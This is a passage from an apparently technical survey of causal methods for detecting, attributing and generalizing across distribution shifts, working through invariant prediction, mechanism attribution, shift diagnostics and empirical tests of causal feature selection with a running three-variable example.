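ICP can still be used if the mechanism of Y changes in only a few environments. Peters and colleagues weaken the null hypothesis to allow interventions on Y in at most V environments, and the user need not know which. A feature set S now satisfies the null hypothesis if P(Y | X_S) is the same in all but at most V environments. The user leaves out each combination of V environments in turn, tests for this invariance in the rest, and rejects S only if every test rejects. The set of direct causes still passes with probability at least 1 − α, because one of the combinations includes every environment in which the mechanism of Y changed.

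For example, take V = 1 and three hospitals. The first follows the original model, the second has a C with variance 4, and the third has the weaker link Y = 0.5C + N_Y. Ordinary ICP rejects every set. Under the weaker hypothesis, {C} and {C, Z} pass because the first two hospitals agree. The empty set and {Z} fail because no two hospitals agree. ICP therefore reports C.

The weaker hypothesis also makes it easier for wrong sets to pass. If the third hospital has the reversed link instead, the distribution of Y is the same there as at the first hospital. The user can leave out the second hospital, the only one where C had shifted, so the empty set passes and ICP returns no variables. More generally, a wrong set is rejected only if it fails no matter which V environments the user leaves out. With only two environments and V = 1, every set passes because the remaining environment has nothing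 to be compared with.

The user also has to choose V, and the guarantee no longer holds if Y's mechanism changed in more than V environments. Peters and colleagues present this as an extension, and they use the ordinary test in their simulations and yeast analysis.

### Invariant matching

Du and Xiang allow Y's coefficients to change in every environment. In their approach, a developer can learn about the new coefficients from data without outcomes, because a variable that Y affects carries information about them.

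Let Y = kC + N_Y, where k varies between environments, and let Z = Y + N_Z as usual. The best predictor of Y from both features is (kC + Z)/2, which the developer can't use at a new hospital without knowing k there. But the best predictor of Z from C is kC, and it needs no outcomes. Substituting it gives

E(Y | C, Z) = ½ E(Z | C) + ½ Z

Both weights are ½ for every k. Du and Xiang call this kind of relation an invariant matching property. At the new hospital, the developer regresses Z on C, uses the result as an extra feature and applies the old weights. After the reversal, the regression gives −C, so the prediction is (Z − C)/2. The error is 0.5, the same as for a developer who knew about the reversal.

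Learning the weights requires outcomes from at least two environments with different values of k. In a single environment, E(Z | C) is a multiple of C, so a regression cannot separate their weights.

The method assumes linear equations and the same causal graph everywhere. It also requires that Y have at least one effect whose mechanism stays the same and that isn't downstream of an effect whose mechanism has changed. If the laboratory reading has reversed instead of the illness, this last condition fails, but the regression of Z on C still gives −C. The method therefore predicts (Z − C)/2 again, with an error of 6.5, compared with 3.5 for the original two-feature predictor. The method also can't correct for a new severity scale, because the scale has no effect on Z.

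A change in the variance of N_Y causes a milder problem. If the variance rises from 1 to 4, the best weights change to 0.2 on E(Z | C) and 0.8 on Z. The developer can still use E(Z | C) alone, which equals E(Y | C), but this discards the extra information in Z.

In their main experiment, Du and Xiang simulated 500 random linear systems with nine variables, using five training and five test environments. When only Y changed, they altered the coefficients of some of its direct causes by up to 2 in training and up to 10 in the test. Existing methods designed for changing environments did no better than ordinary least squares, because none of them allows for changes in Y's mechanism. Invariant matching did better, and by a large margin when features shifted too. Du and Xiang also gradually changed the mechanism of the one effect that the method relies on. Mild changes had little effect on the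 median error, but the errors quickly became more variable.

### Finding causes from changes in Y

Du and colleagues use the same relation to find the direct causes of Y. Their method identifies the causes from an intervention on Y, which would make the data unsuitable for ICP. If the coefficients of all the direct causes change, a prediction of Z can track those changes only if it uses all those causes. In the three-variable model, E(Z | C) contains k because C is the cause whose coefficient changes. They search the data for every matching relation and count each one as a vote for the features used in it to predict the effect.

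In the simulations with changes only in Y, the direct causes received more votes than all other features in about 80% of datasets. The comparison with ICP is uneven because the simulated data satisfied the new method's assumptions and violated ICP's.

Another test used measurements of 11 proteins and lipids in cells, where biologists know the causal graph fairly well. The outcome was the protein MEK1/2, on which the experimenters had intervened in two of the three environments. Its known direct cause, the protein Raf, received the most votes when the analysis used 200 to 600 cases per environment, but not with 700. Even with 200, Raf received only 46% of the votes, when a correct set of relations would have given it all of them. ICP rejected invariance, as it should when the outcome has been intervened on.

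### When the effect of a treatment stays the same

A doctor choosing a treatment needs to know how much difference it makes, and that difference may stay the same even when the outcome's mechanism changes. Suppose severity is Y = kC − T + N_Y, where T is 1 for treated patients and 0 for others. If k changes from 1 to −1, a model fitted before the change will be wrong about the direction of C's effect on severity, but treatment will still lower severity by 1.

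Saengkyongam, Pfister and colleagues (2024), in *Effect-Invariant Mechanisms for Policy Generalization*, call a set of features S effect-invariant if the difference

E(Y | X_S, treatment t) − E(Y | X_S, baseline treatment)

is the same function of X_S in every environment. Equivalently, the expected outcome is the sum of two parts. One depends on the features and the treatment, and is the same everywhere. The other depends on the features and the environment, but not on the treatment.

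Their example has two environments, e = 1 and e = −1, and a hidden variable U:

X = eU + N_X  
Y = T(1 + X) + X + 2e + U + N_Y

A higher Y is better here, and the chance of treatment depends only on X. For someone with X = 1, the expected outcome without treatment is 3.5 in the first environment and −1.5 in the second, but treatment adds 2 in both. In a sample from this system, the ordinary invariance test for {X} gave a p-value of 0.01, while an effect-invariance test gave 0.64. Treating everyone with X above −1 is right in both environments, although no single rule predicts Y well in both.

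The main assumption is that some set of features is effect-invariant in both the training environments and the new one, though this can be tested only in the training environments. Every treatment must also have had some chance of being chosen at each value of the features. Under these conditions, Saengkyongam and colleagues prove that their method does better in a new environment than the best policy that ignores the features. If the environments also differ enough, it has the best worst-case result of any policy. In their main experiment, a partly simulated case study of mobile health interventions, a policy based on an effect-invariant set generalised better to new environments than one that used all the features.

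The definition compares outcomes by subtraction, which doesn't suit every treatment. Suppose a drug halves the risk of death. It lowers the risk by 10 percentage points at a hospital where 20% of patients would otherwise die, and by 2 points at one where 4% would. The effect is not invariant by this definition, even though the drug acts the same way at both hospitals. Saengkyongam and colleagues note that comparing outcomes in other ways, such as by their ratio, would give other versions of the condition.

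### Does adapting to every shift require a causal model?

A model that has information about how its environment has changed can do better than any fixed rule, as the reversal showed. In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove that an agent with low regret under a large enough family of such changes must have learned an approximate causal model of whatever determines its reward. Regret is how far the agent's expected reward falls below that of the best policy with the same information.

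The family consists of local interventions and all their mixtures. A local intervention changes a variable's value in a way that does not depend on other variables, for example by fixing it or adding a constant. A mixture applies each of several interventions with a stated probability. The agent knows the mixture, but not which intervention occurred in a given case.

The proof extracts the causal model from the agent's decisions. For example, suppose 20% of people have a disease, and the agent has to guess whether a person is ill without observing anything about them. Someone then makes the person ill with probability q and otherwise does nothing. The chance of illness is now q + 0.2(1 − q), so the best guess switches from "healthy" to "ill" when q passes 0.375. An observer who sees the agent switch at that point can work out the 20%.

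Next, suppose that someone makes the person ill with probability q and otherwise gives them a certain risk factor. If the agent now switches at q = 1/6, the observer can infer that the risk factor raises the chance of illness to 40%. If the risk factor is replaced with a symptom, such as artificially warmed skin, the agent still switches at q = 0.375 because the symptom does not cause the disease. With enough questions of this kind, the observer can recover both the causal graph and the probabilities.

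With zero regret, the procedure recovers the exact model for almost all decision problems. The exceptions involve coincidences, such as a variable that affects the spread of the reward but never its average. With a small regret, the agent may switch decisions slightly early or late, so the recovered probabilities contain errors that grow in proportion to the regret. Weak causal links may also go undetected. Richens and Everitt tested the procedure on 1,000 random simulated environments, each with two hidden yes-or-no variables, to measure how its accuracy depends on the agent's regret. They also prove the converse, that an agent with an accurate causal model can find a good policy for any such shift.

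The theorem also requires that the best decision depend on the environment, since otherwise the agent would have nothing to adapt to. In addition, the decision must not influence the variables that determine the reward. Diagnosis meets this condition, but choosing a treatment does not, because the treatment affects the outcome.

The theorem does not apply to a fixed predictor, because the proof needs a separate policy for every shift. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026), a later paper whose co-authors include Richens and Everitt, makes this explicit by defining an agent as a map from shifts to policies. In its example, a system that answers questions about the weather learns that a station's wind gauge has jammed and always shows no wind. A capable agent stops relying on the gauge and estimates the wind from the other measurements. A fixed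 predictor has only one policy, so it would go on reporting no wind. In the disease example, it would give the same guess for every q, so an observer would learn almost nothing from it.

A fixed predictor can still have low regret over a small family of shifts without causal knowledge. The rule 2Z/3 has zero regret compared with other rules that use only Z, both before and after the reversal of Y, but it contains no information about how C affects Y. If an intervention forces Y to have an average of 3, the rule's regret rises to 1.

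An agent that adapts without being told about the shift has to infer it from data, which is sometimes impossible. For example, an agent that sees only C and Z cannot tell whether the link from C to Y or the link from Y to Z has reversed. If it knew which link had reversed, it could reach an error of 0.5 in either case. Without that knowledge, the best it can do on average over the two cases is predict 0 for everyone, which gives an error of 2.

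## Which shifts do real datasets contain, and how can a tester tell them apart?

A few confirmed outcomes would show whether the illness or the laboratory reading has reversed, because severe cases have low readings only if the reading has reversed. Testers rarely have a record of what changed in a real environment, so they have to infer it from such evidence. How much they can infer depends on what they already know about the causes.

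### Testing P(X), P(Y) and the two conditionals

Maia Polo, Izbicki and colleagues (2022), in *A unified framework for dataset shift diagnostics*, present DetectShift, a method that compares labelled data from an old and a new environment. It tests separately whether P(X, Y), P(X), P(Y), P(X | Y) and P(Y | X) have changed. It also measures the size of each change by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the new distribution from the old one. These divergences add up in two ways, which match the two factorisations of the joint distribution:

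KL(X, Y) = KL(X) + KL(Y | X) = KL(Y) + KL(X | Y)

To estimate these divergences, the user pools the two datasets and trains a classifier to predict which environment each case came from. If the datasets are equally large and the classifier gives 3-to-1 odds that a case came from the new environment, such cases are about three times as common there as in the old one. The average logarithm of these odds over held-out new cases estimates the divergence. The user does this for X, for Y and for both together, then subtracts the divergence for X or for Y from the joint divergence to get the two conditional divergences.

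DetectShift then checks whether each divergence could be due to chance. For P(X), P(Y) and P(X, Y), it shuffles the environment labels many times and counts how often the shuffled data give a divergence at least as large as the real one. For P(X | Y), it shuffles only among cases with the same outcome, so a continuous outcome must be binned first. For P(Y | X), it fits a model of Y given X and replaces the new outcomes with random draws from that model. This last test controls false alarms only if the model fits well, because a poor fit can look like a change in P(Y | X), as it did when a straight line was fitted to Y = C².

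The table shows the exact divergences for the three-variable model, with X = (C, Z), when different changes raise an average by 2.

| Change | P(X, Y) | P(X) | P(Y given X) | P(Y) | P(X given Y) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher mean of C | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Higher baseline of Y | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Higher mean of Z | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Y resampled to a higher mean | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1 | 0 |

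Every row comes from one change, but each sets off at least four of the five alarms, so the zeros are more informative than the number of alarms. Maia Polo and colleagues created label shift in two image datasets and a set of food reviews, which left P(X | Y) as the only conditional or marginal distribution that didn't change. DetectShift detected every kind of change except one in P(X | Y). But a test may also miss a change because there are too few cases.

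They also applied DetectShift to Brazilian credit records from August 2019 to May 2020, using 20,000 people per month. The outcome was whether a person would fall 30 days behind on a debt within three months. P(X) and P(X | Y) drifted from the start. From February 2020, when the three-month outcome periods began to overlap the pandemic, changes in P(Y) and P(Y | X) made up a larger share of the total change. The researchers suspect that longer payment periods and lower interest rates were responsible. If so, and the records omit this relief, it would look like a change in the outcome mechanism, as the unrecorded preventive drug did in the previous section.

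Another experiment mixed images from USPS, a second collection of handwritten digits, into MNIST. DetectShift found changes in P(X) and P(X | Y) but no clear change in P(Y) or P(Y | X). This pattern fits covariate shift, and importance weighting improved a classifier's predictions, as expected. But the digit causes the image, so the collections differed in the mechanism that produces the images. P(Y | X) can stay almost the same under such a change because a legible image nearly determines the digit in either style.

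Two different mechanism shifts can also produce the same test result. Reversing either the mechanism of Y or the mechanism of Z leaves P(Y) unchanged and changes the other four distributions. DetectShift treats C and Z as a single block X, so it flags the same distributions in both cases. A tester could find which mechanism changed by comparing P(Y | C) and P(Z | Y) separately, but would have to know that these two conditionals are the mechanisms.

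### Attributing a change to mechanisms

*Why did the distribution change?* (Budhathoki, Janzing and colleagues, 2021) starts from a causal graph and data from two environments. It uses the graph to split the divergence between the two joint distributions into one term per mechanism. If the baseline of Y rises by 2 in the three-variable model, the total divergence is 2, and under the graph C → Y → Z all of it falls in the term for Y's mechanism.

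The answer depends on the graph. The backward system Z → Y → C also fits the data before and after this change. It assigns 0.67 to Z, 0.33 to Y and 1 to C, so a tester who used it would report three changed mechanisms instead of one. Budhathoki and colleagues acknowledge that the data and background knowledge identify the attribution only if they identify the graph.

Often a tester wants to explain a change in a single variable, such as a rise in average severity. The method then replaces the old mechanisms with the new ones one at a time and records the change in the average at each step. Suppose the mean of C rises from 0 to 1 and the equation for Y changes to Y = 2C + N_Y, so that average severity rises from 0 to 2. If C's distribution changes first, it adds 1 and the new equation adds another 1. If the equation changes first, it adds nothing, because C still averages 0, and the shift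 in C then adds 2.

Budhathoki and colleagues avoid choosing an order by using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff. It averages each mechanism's contribution over all possible orders. Here it attributes 1.5 to the shift in C and 0.5 to the new equation.

Estimated mechanisms always differ slightly between samples, even if nothing has changed, so the method first tests whether each variable is independent of the environment given its direct causes. If the test finds no change, the user can estimate that mechanism from the pooled data and set its contribution to zero.

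In simulations with two to five variables and a known graph, the estimated contributions were close to the truth when the researchers fitted linear regressions to linear data. With boosted trees, a more flexible method, the errors grew with the size of the shifts. Poorly estimated mechanisms therefore distort the attribution even when the graph is known.

The real-data example uses 1994 US census data, with men and women as the two environments. The outcome is whether a person earned more than $50,000. In the graph, education affects occupation, and both affect income. The method attributed almost all of the difference in income to P(occupation | education), and almost none to P(education) or P(income | education, occupation). Nobody knows the correct attribution, and a graph that included working hours might produce a different one.

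*Why did the Model Fail?* (2022) applies the same approach to a model's performance, treating each changed mechanism as a soft intervention. This is closer to what a tester wants to know, but averaging over the orders in which the changes could be made can hide changes that offset each other. Suppose the baseline of Y rises by 2 and the laboratory machine also starts to read 2 too high. Either change alone raises the error of (C + Z)/2 from 0.5 to 1.5, but together they cancel and the error stays at 0.5. Each change adds 1 to the error if it comes first and subtracts 1 if it comes second, so both Shapley values are 0. Repairing the machine would then raise the error to 1.5.

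### Can a tester skip the graph?

A simpler approach is to assume that the intervention targeted the variable whose distribution changed most. Song, Mueller and Manatakis (2026) tested this in *Causal Intelligence for Constraint-Aware Intervention Design to Induce State Transitions*, using simulated systems of 100 variables. When they intervened on one variable, it showed the largest shift in 60% of runs, but when they intervened on ten, only 24% of them on average were among the ten variables that shifted most. Their own method, which learns a graph and uses mechanism attribution, correctly identified 100% of the targets in the first case and 95% in the second.

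The variable that shifts most is often downstream of the one whose mechanism changed. If Y = 3C + N_Y and the mean of C rises by 1, the mean of Y rises by 3. *Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps* (2025) gives a better rule of thumb than looking for the largest shift, which is that a variable's mechanism has changed if the variable shifts while its direct causes remain stable. The tester still has to know the direct causes, and the rule can miss changes. For example, reversing the link from C to Y changes the mechanism of Y but can leave the distributions of both variables the same.

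### Learning the graph from sparse changes

When the causal graph is unknown, changes between environments can help identify it. Perry, von Kügelgen and Schölkopf (2022), in *Causal Discovery in Heterogeneous Environments Under the Sparse Mechanism Shift Hypothesis*, assume that environments differ in at least one mechanism but not in all of them. With two variables, this means that exactly one mechanism changes. Barring coincidences, that change alters both factors of the non-causal factorisation, as in the first section's example with C and Y, but only one factor of the causal factorisation, so a tester can identify the direction of causation by finding the factorisation with a single change.

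The Mechanism Shift Score is designed for larger systems. For each graph that fits the independences in the data, the user compares every pair of environments and counts how many of the graph's conditional distributions change. The true graph always has the lowest count, though other graphs can tie with it.

In the three-variable model, C and Z are independent given Y, which leaves three possible graphs. The table shows the graphs' scores for two environments that differ in one mechanism.

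| Graph | Mean of C rises | Baseline of Y rises | Mean of Z rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| C → Y → Z (true) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C ← Y → Z | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| C ← Y ← Z | 3 | 3 | 2 |

A change in C or Y identifies the whole graph. A change in Z does not determine the direction between C and Y, for the same reason that it didn't help ICP find C. ICP cannot use a change in Y, but the Mechanism Shift Score can, because it does not require any particular mechanism to stay fixed. The theory excludes coincidences such as the reversal Y = −C + N_Y, which leaves the distribution of Y unchanged and so gives all three graphs a score of 1.

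Comparing environments in pairs can reveal sparse shifts that pooling hides. Suppose three hospitals each differ from a fourth in one mechanism, the first in C's, the second in Y's and the third in Z's. Pooling all four shows that all three mechanisms vary, but not that each of the three hospitals differs from the fourth in only one.

Perry and colleagues prove that the probability of a unique correct answer approaches 1 as the number of environments grows, if every mechanism has some chance of changing and some chance of staying the same. A strong guarantee can require many environments. With three possible graphs and a 50% chance that any given mechanism differs between two environments, their bound puts the probability at 29% or higher for 10 environments and 83% or higher for 20.

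They also applied the score to measurements of 11 proteins in nine experimental conditions. Most of the arrows matched the accepted network, and the exceptions were arrows whose direction is disputed or that may belong to feedback loops. The researchers had taken the set of possible graphs from the accepted network, so they tested only the direction of the arrows.

The method also assumes that no hidden common causes vary within an environment. Sparsity is hard to check, and Perry and colleagues stress that it is only a hypothesis about causal systems.

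### Finding changed mechanisms without learning every arrow

A tester may only want to know which mechanisms changed. Xia, Cui and colleagues (2025) present an algorithm for this, CMSI, in *Identifying Causal Mechanism Shifts Under Additive Models with Arbitrary Noise*. CMSI takes datasets from several environments and returns the variables whose mechanisms differ. It assumes that each variable is a function of its direct causes plus independent noise, that there are no hidden common causes, and that an intervention may remove arrows from the causal graph but not add any.

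CMSI uses the score function, which records how steeply the logarithm of the probability density rises or falls as each variable changes. (This score has nothing to do with the Mechanism Shift Score.) The algorithm works backwards from variables that have no effects on the others, called leaves:

1. In each environment, regress every variable on all the others and keep the residuals.
2. Find a variable whose part of the score function depends only on its own residual. Such a variable is a leaf.
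3. Choose a variable that is a leaf in every environment, and repeat the check on the pooled data. If the score function no longer depends only on the residual, the mechanism of that variable has changed.
4. Remove the variable and repeat until none are left.

For example, Z is a leaf in the three-variable model, and its part of the score function is −(Z − Y), the negative of its noise. Until Z is removed, Y's part also contains a term from the equation for Z, because Y causes Z. In most nonlinear systems, this extra term shows that Y is not a leaf. In the three-variable model, however, Y's part is C + Z − 2Y, which is −2 times its residual Y − (C + Z)/2, so Y looks like a leaf too. The theory excludes linear systems with normal noise for this reason.

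The main theorem guarantees that, with unlimited data, the pooled check detects a changed leaf unless the function linking it to its causes is the same in every environment. It therefore doesn't cover a laboratory machine that becomes noisier but has the same average reading at each severity. Xia and colleagues report that CMSI identified changed variables more accurately than existing methods on various simulated datasets, including some with 50 variables. The computing time grows with the cube of the number of cases, so twice as many cases take about eight times as long.

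### Testing before the outcomes arrive

Most of these methods need outcomes from the new environment if the question involves Y. A company that predicts which customers will leave may have to wait months to find out who left. In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) study how to estimate a model's current performance before the outcomes arrive. They recreate the observed change on old data with known outcomes and measure the model's performance there.

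A customer's true features can differ from the features that the company's software records, so a change in the recorded features can come from the customers or from the software. If recorded listening time falls at a music streaming service, people may be listening less, or the software may have failed to match some users with their activity. Only a real drop in listening makes people more likely to cancel. A tester therefore can't tell from the recorded shift alone which mechanism a test should reproduce.

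Suppose the average laboratory reading Z rises from 0 to 2 and its variance stays the same. If the average rose because the mean of C rose by 2, the patients are sicker and the effect-only predictor 2Z/3 has an error of 1.11. If it rose because the machine reads 2 too high, Z has the same distribution but the error is 2.44. Subtracting 2 from each reading would reduce the error to 0.67 in the second case but increase it to 4.67 in the first.

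Leest and colleagues compared two existing ways to estimate performance, using a model that predicts whether streaming customers will cancel. Importance weighting is right if only the mix of customers has changed. Optimal transport pairs each new record with an old one and keeps the old outcome, which is right if only how the data is recorded has changed. They oversampled inactive users in one scenario, set the recorded activity of half the users to zero in another, and did both in a third.

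The table shows the average error in estimating the model's F1-score, a measure of classification accuracy that runs from 0 to 1. The first column of results gives the error from assuming that performance has not changed.

| What changed | Assume no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Recording | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

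Each method was accurate only when the mechanism it models was the only one that had changed. When both had changed, assuming the same performance as before would have been better than using either method. After the recording error, many active users were recorded as having no activity. Importance weighting failed there because it gave extra weight to users in the old data who really had no activity, and those users often cancelled. Optimal transport failed in the first scenario because it kept the old outcomes for customers who had become more likely to cancel.

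The researchers built the scenarios to satisfy or violate each method's assumption, so the table can't show how often either kind of change occurs, but it shows that a wrong assumption can lead to serious errors. They propose using the company's software logs to find recording faults, reproducing those faults on old labelled data, and adjusting separately for the change in customers. Across several real datasets with simulated faults, separating the two sources of change generally improved the estimates. The logs can only reveal faults in the parts of the software that the company monitors.

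### Do causal features predict better in real data?

If the outcome mechanism is stable and feature mechanisms often change, models that use only causes of the outcome should do well in new environments. In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) tested this on 16 classification tasks in health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Each dataset contained several domains, such as demographic groups, and they tested the models on domains left out of training.

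The researchers read the research on each outcome and sorted the features by hand. They counted a feature as causal only if it almost certainly affects the outcome and the reverse is hard to argue. The wider "arguably causal" set added features that plausibly affect the outcome and features where causation may run both ways. Some tasks had anti-causal features, which are effects of the outcome. In the diabetes task, the causal features were education, former smoking, sex and marital status. Obesity and diet were only arguably causal because people with diabetes often change their habits and may gain weight from insulin. High blood pressure and heart disease were anti-causal.

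| Task | All features | Arguably causal | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 25 | 17 | 4 |
| Income | 23 | 15 | 4 |
| Voting | 54 | 36 | 8 |
| Sepsis | 40 | 39 | 5 |
| Hospital mortality | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 |

In all 16 tasks, models with every feature were more accurate than models with only causal features, both in the training domains and in the new ones. Models with the arguably causal features fell between the two. Within the margin of error, accuracy dropped no more between domains for models with every feature than for models with only causal features. Adding anti-causal features to the causal set improved accuracy in new domains, although in theory these are the features to be wary of.

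Special training methods did not change the result. Eight tasks had enough training domains to run invariant risk minimization and similar methods, which typically did about as well as ordinary models restricted to causal or arguably causal features. Invariant causal prediction (ICP) and other discovery algorithms either failed to run or chose features that predicted no better than those the researchers selected. The findings also held when the researchers allowed for having misclassified individual features.

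### Why did using every feature help?

One explanation is that the feature mechanisms changed too little. In the three-variable model, using Z is better than using C alone until the link from Y to Z loses about 62% of its strength. In Nastl and Hardt's simulations, causal features likewise gave the best accuracy in new domains only after a strong shift. For an effect such as high blood pressure, a moderate change seems more likely than a reversal, since diabetes damages blood vessels in every demographic group.

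This would explain why extra features improve accuracy, but it doesn't easily explain the result on accuracy drops. If P(Y | causes) were the same everywhere, a well-fitted causal model should lose accuracy only when the new domain has more cases that are hard to predict. A model that also uses effects would be exposed to changes in those effects, so its accuracy should drop more.

Missing causes help explain this. The causal set for diabetes leaves out obesity, and five features can't include every cause of death in a hospital. Suppose severity is Y = C + D + N_Y, where D is an unrecorded cause with mean 0 and variance 1, and Z = Y + N_Z as before. The best predictor from C alone has an error of 2, while C/3 + 2Z/3 has an error of 0.67. If D averages 2 in a new domain, these errors rise to 6 and 1.11. The second error rises much less because Z reflects the missing cause.

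A conservative choice of causal features therefore makes this problem worse, because it excludes causes whose status is uncertain as well as effects of the outcome. Arguably causal features did better than causal ones, which fits this explanation but isn't conclusive, because the arguably causal set may also contain features that are partly effects.

The outcome mechanism may also have changed. As the previous section showed, a higher baseline of Y harms the cause-only predictor much more than the two-feature predictor. From the recorded features alone, a tester cannot distinguish a changed outcome mechanism from a shift in an unrecorded cause such as D. For example, P(diabetes | education, smoking, sex, marital status) would change if doctors diagnosed diabetes more readily in one group, or if that group had a risk factor missing from the data.

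Jiashuo Liu, Tianyu Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced WhyShift, a collection of tabular datasets with natural shifts, in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*. Changes in P(Y | X) were the most common kind in their tests, although much robustness research focuses on changes in P(X). Hidden causes and changed feature mechanisms can also alter P(Y | X), so this result does not show that the outcome mechanism changed. But it makes covariate shift a poor default assumption for tabular data.

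Nastl and Hardt conclude that their results do not contradict the theory, but that its assumptions are unlikely to hold in data like theirs. They place the burden of proof on supporters of causal methods to find real benchmarks where those methods succeed. This seems fair for the tasks they studied. A developer choosing features for a census or health survey model should usually start with all of them. However, the causal guarantees cover the worst case over many possible changes, and a few test domains may not include a severe one. If one hospital uses a portable scanner for sick patients and another uses it for healthy ones, a model that learned to predict illness from the scanner type at the first hospital would still make errors at the second.

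*CausalShift* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, reports a similar contrast between constructed and natural shifts. Its software diagnoses the type of shift and chooses a correction. On Colored MNIST, where the researchers know that the link between colour and label reverses, it reduced the gap in accuracy between old and new data by 72.5 percentage points. On five census tasks where the new data came from a different place, it only matched ordinary training.

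### What a mechanism-preserving test leaves out

The shifts chosen for an evaluation limit what we can conclude from a good result. *CAFE* (Malarkkan, Ying and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that builds new features by transforming and combining existing ones. The system first estimates a causal graph, then favours combinations that involve estimated causes of the outcome, though it can still use other features when they improve predictions.

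The researchers tested CAFE on two kinds of shift. The first was artificial changes to the inputs that preserved every mechanism linking variables to their direct causes. Under these changes, CAFE's performance fell roughly a quarter to a third as much as that of the strongest correlation-based methods. This supports a claim about changes in the mix of cases, but it doesn't show what would happen if a feature mechanism or the outcome mechanism changed.

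In the three-variable model, a mechanism-preserving test can change only the distribution of C. As shown earlier, the two-feature predictor passes this test and the effect-only predictor fails it. A low score can therefore reveal that a model is badly fitted or lacks a cause, but a high score doesn't show how much a model relies on Z.

The second kind of shift was natural: using US census data, the researchers trained models on California and tested them on Texas and Ohio, and trained models on 2014 and tested them on 2018. CAFE kept 91.4% to 95.2% of its original performance. In two of the three comparisons, GRFG, a similar system without causal guidance, did worse in the new environment than a model that used the raw features.

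These results are more relevant to actual use but harder to interpret. Malarkkan and colleagues acknowledge that the natural shifts may not preserve the mechanisms, and nobody knows which mechanisms changed between California and Texas. CAFE may have done better because its features depend on stable causes, or because it found more useful combinations that happened to work in all three states. The comparison does not conflict with Nastl and Hardt's findings, because CAFE uses causal estimates to guide its search and does not discard every feature that doesn't qualify as a cause.
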